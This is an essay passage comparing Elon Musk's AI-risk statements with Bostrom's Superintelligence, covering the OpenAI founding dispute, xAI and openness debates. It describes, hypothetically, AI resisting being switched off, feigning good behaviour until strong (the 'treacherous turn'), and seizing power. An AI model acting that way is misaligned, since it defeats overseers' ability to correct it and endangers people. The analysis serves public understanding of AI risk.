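Musk gave his own version of perverse instantiation in the October 2014 interview with Isaacson. He imagined a self-improving machine whose "optimisation or utility function", the measure of success it tries to maximise, was harmful to humanity. If the function were just to get rid of spam email, he said, the machine might determine that "the best way of getting rid of spam is getting rid of humans". IBTimes UK noted that the crowd laughed. The fuller wording quoted here is from Shortlist's *Real life Tony Stark fears AI could 'delete' humans*.

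Musk's spam filter example summarizes part of the book well. The filter has a dull goal, becomes very intelligent without acquiring a better one, and kills people without malice. But Musk left out instrumental convergence. His filter removes people because they send spam, so a listener could conclude that an AI would be safe if its goal had nothing to do with people. Bostrom's pi calculator has such a goal, and it is still dangerous because it would seek resources and resist being turned off.

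Musk gave the more famous speech about two weeks later, at the MIT symposium on Friday 24 October, a date inferred from Fortune's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (2014). He guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and said that "with artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon". He then described the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon, and added, "Doesn't work out," according to the transcript in CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*.

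The speech is about the control problem, but it is less faithful to Bostrom than the spam filter example. The book includes the summoner's misplaced confidence but not the demon's wickedness, which encourages the idea that AI is dangerous only if it turns evil. In his review, Brundage makes a more exact comparison of a superintelligence to a genie that does what people asked for, not what they wished they had asked for.

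### Merging with machines

In 2018 Musk told Axios that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI, which is part of the case for Neuralink, his brain-implant company. Bostrom had already considered and doubted this remedy in *Superintelligence*. He expected progress with such implants to be very hard at first, and argued that even if they worked, most of the combined system's intelligence would eventually be in the computer. People would then still have to make sure that the computer's goals were good.

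### The curious machine

Musk departs most from the book in claiming that a curious AI would spare humanity. He first made this claim in April 2023, when he announced plans for a "maximum truth-seeking" AI called TruthGPT. He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out an interesting part of it, just as humans respect chimpanzees and would not exterminate them (The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI aims to find out what the hell is really* (2023)). That July he said his new company, xAI, would train its models to be "maximally curious", and that such an AI would be "pro-humanity" because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023).

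Musk argued that a mind that wanted to understand the universe would lose something irreplaceable if it destroyed humanity. He reasoned that humanity is probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system put together. Nobody has found any sign of consciousness elsewhere, which suggests that it is extremely rare (CMSWire's *Elon Musk launches xAI to solve the universe's biggest mysteries*). The plan also avoids the hard problem of explicitly programming morality into xAI's models. Musk was modest about it, calling it "the best thing that I can come up with" for AI safety, according to Silicon UK's *Elon Musk Launches AI Startup xAI*.

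This contradicts the orthogonality thesis only if Musk means every superintelligence. In the transcript on Readwise, he also said that humanity is more interesting "to a super intelligence" than its absence. If that were true of every superintelligence, what a mind finds interesting would not depend on its goals, and the thesis would be false. A superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate pi would have no more use for a person than for an asteroid of the same mass. In 2012, Bostrom listed "scientific curiosity" among the values that we cannot assume a superintelligence will have.

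If Musk means only a machine that xAI has deliberately made curious, he and Bostrom agree that someone could build it. The weak step in Musk's argument is the claim that curiosity would lead the machine to spare people. It would keep them alive because they are informative, and Bostrom warned against relying on such reasons, because they disappear when circumstances change. The machine might learn more by experimenting on people than by leaving them alone. It might need only a few of them, or decide that it had learned enough. Dazed pointed out that humans are intensely curious about nature and have still wiped out entire species.

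The way people treat chimpanzees is also evidence against Musk's proposal that an AI's curiosity would protect humans. People find chimpanzees fascinating, but have caged them, experimented on them and cleared their forests. In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, Musk compared the coming gap between AI and humans to the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and doubted that humans would still be in control in ten years. For curiosity to protect people, the machine would also have to care what happens to them, which his proposal doesn't address.

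### The very smart child

In court in April 2026, Musk compared AI that becomes much smarter than humans to a "very smart child". When the child grows up, he said, "you can't control that child", but you can instil values such as honesty, integrity and being good (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with his 2023 plan to rely on curiosity instead of explicit morality, and it is much closer to Bostrom's view. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence might become unstoppable, and that its designers therefore had to give it human-friendly motivations at the start.

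The comparison makes the job sound easier than Bostrom thinks it is. A child is born with a human brain, ready to feel sympathy, shame and a wish to please. Bostrom wrote that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the slapstick comedian Benny Hill were close neighbours in the space of all possible minds. Parents only have to move a child a short distance within that neighbourhood, while a machine might start anywhere. Today's chatbots learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they may start closer to us than the machines Bostrom had in mind, which somewhat helps Musk's case. But they could learn to describe human values without adopting them.

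Mistakes would also be harder to correct. A teenager may grow out of bad values, but instrumental convergence gives a machine reason to protect whatever goals it already has, and to behave well while it is weak. Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is the moment when it stops pretending. Until then, its makers could not tell from its behavior whether they had raised it well. Honesty, the first value on Musk's list, would help most here, but only if someone could verify that the machine had it.

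Musk has become more certain that control will fail. In 2014 he compared AI to a demon and wanted people to be careful with it. In August 2026, according to Landymore (2026) in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, he told staff at Cursor, which SpaceX had just bought, that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control. Bostrom describes the control problem as very hard, but he wrote his book hoping that people would solve it before building superintelligence.

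## Dominance by a single actor, and Musk's remedy

### From a lead to a singleton

Bostrom's argument that one project could come to dominate the world starts from the speed of the takeoff, because a faster takeoff turns the same head start into a much larger gap in capability. If two projects follow the same path to superintelligence six months apart, and capability doubles every 18 months, the leader's machine is only about 1.3 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable, and if capability doubles every week, about 67 million times.

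In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a lead large enough for world domination a decisive strategic advantage. He thought that if a takeoff lasted only days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before another had begun. If it lasted decades, several projects would probably advance together. If it lasted months or years, either outcome was possible. Musk's recent forecasts imply a takeoff of about four years, which falls in this last range.

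A project with such an advantage might not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would have fewer reasons to hold back. Unlike a government, for example, it wouldn't have to fear that some of its members would seize the new power.

If the leader did use its advantage to stop all competitors, it could form a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top. Bostrom's term covers a tyranny, but also a democratic world government that can settle disputes between countries. His 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* gives a reason to want a singleton. Suppose that it becomes cheap to engineer a microbe that devastates the natural environment, while protection against it remains very expensive. In a world of many independent powers,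 someone would eventually release the microbe, perhaps by accident or in a war. A singleton might be able to prevent this through central coordination.

Bostrom also fears that developers racing to be first may accept a higher risk of catastrophe to save time. So he has reasons to fear a close race as well as one developer getting far ahead, while Musk has mostly talked about the danger of a single leader.

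### Two kinds of dictator

Musk was already worried about who would control AI when he tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind at the end of 2013. His emails to OpenAI's other founders, made public through his lawsuit, show how strong the worry had become by 2016. On 19 February 2016 he wrote that the probability of "DeepMind creating a deep mind" was rising every year and would probably pass 10% within two or three years (OpenAI, 2024). Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He gave no evidence in the email that DeepMind had such a philosophy.

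Musk's statements mix the fear that a machine might take power for itself with the fear that a person or company might use an obedient machine to take power. Solving the control problem would remove only the first danger. It could make the second worse, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be an ideal tool for a dictator.

In 2016 Musk said in a documentary that the biggest risk was an AI that followed the will of the people who set its goals, rather than one with "a will of its own", as Fortune (2016) reported. In his example, a hedge fund tells its AI to maximise the value of its portfolio, and the AI bets against consumer stocks, buys defence stocks and starts a war. But nobody at the fund wanted a war, so the example actually describes an AI that its owners fail to control.

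He separated the two more clearly that September in an interview with Altman (2016), *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*. Musk said he was less worried that AI would act on its own "right off the bat" than that someone would use it badly, or that a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency would steal it. To reduce that danger, he wanted to make the technology widely available. He proposed brain implants that would merge people with AI as protection against the machine itself. He said nobody would then need to fear an "evil dictator AI", "because we are the AI, collectively".

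Musk combined the fears again in *Do You Trust This Computer?*, a documentary by Chris Paine that he promoted on Twitter on 6 April 2018. If a company or a small group developed "godlike digital super-intelligence", he said in the film, "they could take over the world". He added that an evil human dictator would at least die one day, but an AI never would, so it could become "an immortal dictator, from which we could never escape" (Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'*). Musk moves from a company taking over the world to an AI ruling it. Ducharme (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*, understandably misread the passage as saying that the developer would become the immortal dictator. An AI that kept enforcing its owners' wishes after their deaths could link the two ideas, but Musk doesn't explain the connection.

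### Spreading AI widely

In the same film Musk said that the "least scary future" he could think of was one in which "we have at least democratised AI", according to SmartCompany. He had proposed the same remedy when he and Altman announced OpenAI as a non-profit on 11 December 2015. He told the journalist Steven Levy that one school of thought favoured many AIs and the other a small number, and that "we think probably many is good". The Future of Life Institute's copy of *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander criticised the plan, includes this exchange.

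The plan is most defensible as a precaution against trusting the wrong people. Nobody knows in advance which company or government would use a superintelligence well, and even a trustworthy owner could lose it to a thief. If many people had AIs of similar ability, all the others would oppose a single bad owner. OpenAI's founders expected many independent AIs to stop bad ones, much as people work together to stop criminals, according to an account quoted in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023).

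Bostrom's paper adds two arguments for openness. Developers who expect to share the benefits of AI even if they lose the race have less reason to cut corners. Outside researchers who can examine a system may also notice dangers its makers have convinced themselves don't exist.

Musk heard the main objection within a month. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is blacked out in the released emails, warned him that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger, and sent him a link to Alexander's essay. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk answered "Yup" to his email. Sutskever had explained that the "Open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

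Musk was therefore privately willing to have OpenAI stop publishing its research at some point, although he kept publicly recommending that AI be widely available. He may have seen no conflict, since a company can let people use an AI without telling them how to build one.

### Bostrom's analysis of openness

In his 2017 paper, Bostrom quoted Musk's remark to Levy that "the best defense against the misuse of AI" was to give AI to as many people as possible. He agreed that openness would make it less likely that one developer could monopolise the benefits. (He also thanked all three founders of DeepMind for comments or discussion. They had an interest in the subject, though his argument doesn't depend on their word.)

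His main objection is that openness shortens the leader's lead. When all developers have the same algorithms and code, they differ only in computing power and data. Suppose a working AI needs another six months of development before its makers can control it. A developer with a six-month lead could do that work and still finish first. A developer with no lead would have to choose between safety and winning, and if it chose safety, a less careful rival might decide what happened next. A developer whose safety measures made its AI slower would also be at a disadvantage in a close race. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

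More competitors make it more likely that at least one will be reckless. If each team independently has a 5% chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is about 14% with three teams and 64% with twenty. Real teams influence each other, so these figures only illustrate the problem.

Openness might not even prevent dominance. If everyone has the algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computers, usually rich companies and governments. But if computers are plentiful and only one idea is missing, a small group could add it to everyone else's published work and win. The outcome depends on whether computing power or ideas are scarcer. OpenAI's history suggests that computing power is scarcer, because by 2017 its founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars to pay for it.

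Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep each other in check on people's behalf. He pointed out that competition among modern humans did little for the other human species that once lived alongside them. Open development could also leave many AIs with the same flaw, because their makers would have copied the same code. This is the most serious problem for Musk's analogy with people who unite against criminals, which assumes that most of the AIs would be on our side. That assumption is reasonable if people can control the AIs, but in that case the only danger is people misusing them.

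Bostrom called his conclusions tentative. He favoured openness about safety techniques and goals, and thought openness about code might do little harm while advanced AI was still far off, because the information would spread anyway. But he judged that a closer race would probably increase existential risk overall. He added that a developer who can stop being open later hasn't credibly promised to share anything. This objection applies to the plan Sutskever had described and Musk had approved.

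### The fear turned on Musk

By the summer of 2017, Musk and OpenAI's other leaders had agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise enough money. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half of the company. OpenAI says he explained on a call that he didn't care about the shares personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

On 13 September Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He wanted a board of about twelve people, or sixteen if the board ended up "deciding the fate of the world", and expected to have a quarter of the influence on the larger board. Accounts of the dispute often omit that he proposed to give up control over time.

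Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, did not trust the arrangement. On 20 September they told Musk that it gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", in an email that ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* also quoted. They wrote that he had said he didn't want that control but had shown during the negotiation that it was extremely important to him. They reminded him that he feared Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", said they shared the fear, and argued that it was therefore a bad idea "to create a structure where you could become a dictator if ...".

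Musk replied nine minutes later without answering their argument. "Guys, I've had enough," he wrote, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

OpenAI published the email while fighting Musk's lawsuit, and it chose messages that helped its case. But the text is almost identical in the court's exhibits, and Sutskever and Brockman wrote the email years before anyone sued. They argued that even if Musk didn't want to be a dictator, his intentions might change once the company was close to AGI, and by then nobody could remove him. Musk had made the same argument against leaving AI to Google.

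Musk's last emails were about OpenAI losing to Google. In January 2018 he wrote that it was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and proposed making it part of Tesla. Brockman answered that OpenAI should not destroy the world in a race to finish first. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. Musk left the board in February. That December he wrote that without a dramatic change in resources, the probability of OpenAI mattering next to Google was "0%. Not 1%". OpenAI then got far more resources, with much of the money coming from Microsoft, and released ChatGPT four years later.

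### xAI

Musk started xAI in March 2023, according to OpenAI's timeline. In April he told Tucker Carlson that he wanted to create a third option besides Google and OpenAI, which by then was close to Microsoft. This fits half of his reasoning from 2015, since a new competitor makes it harder for one company to dominate. He had already concluded in 2018 that a serious competitor would need billions of dollars a year, more than he thought donations could provide.

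xAI fits the other half badly. The original plan was that nobody would hold the technology alone and that its developers would have no financial reason to take risks, but xAI gave Musk an AI company of his own. By Bostrom's reasoning, another well-funded developer near the front also leaves everyone less room to slow down.

The conflict came up in court in April 2026, when Musk testified that the way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it. He later acknowledged that xAI was for-profit, as Axios reported. Asked why he had not made it a charity, he replied, "For profit companies can be socially beneficial" (Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026)). That is a reasonable position, but it undermines his testimony that OpenAI couldn't be safe because it sought a profit.

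OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk's concern for safety grew whenever someone else was in charge. The judge found it "ironic" that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks his lawyers described. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports Altman's testimony that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death. Altman was defending himself, so his claim needs more caution than the 2017 emails. Savitt's suggestion fits those emails well, but it doesn't show that Musk's fear is insincere. Someone who believes that AI will give one person enormous power may also believe that he is the safest person to have it.

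### Bostrom on races, pauses and delay

Bostrom has become more willing to accept the risks of building superintelligence. In September 2025 he said that the world seemed to be "on the track towards" AGI and that "completely reorganizing society could be a positive thing" (Al-Sibai, 2025, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*).

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years remaining, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, doing so increases life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x can be as high as 97%. This limit depends heavily on the medicine, and would be 33%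 if a superintelligence added only 20 years.

Waiting can still be worthwhile, because safety research lowers the risk. But about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 31 million in six months. When Bostrom weighs these deaths against the progress of safety research, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and research is slow. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly organised pause could do more harm than good.

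These calculations include only people already alive, whereas Bostrom's case for caution in "Astronomical Waste" also included future generations. He hasn't withdrawn that argument. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he had left that perspective for later work that "might never get done", and that other factors would affect an overall judgement. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom nevertheless called the paper a case for accelerationism, which Haggstrom finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The label fits Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly, but not his advice to stop before deployment.

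In a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, Bostrom doubted that companies would slow down voluntarily, given commercial pressure and competition with China. He still thought that a short slowdown just before superintelligence could greatly improve safety, according to Shortform's *#2525*, a summary of the conversation. By his 2017 argument, a developer can stop at that point without falling behind only if it has a lead or its rivals stop too. Adding competitors, as Musk proposes, makes both conditions less likely.

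Musk signed the call for a pause in 2023, but he now runs one of the companies in the race. In August 2026 he told staff that humans would inevitably lose control of AI. If he is right, a pause would only postpone that loss, whereas Bostrom thinks a pause of a few months at the right moment might prevent it.
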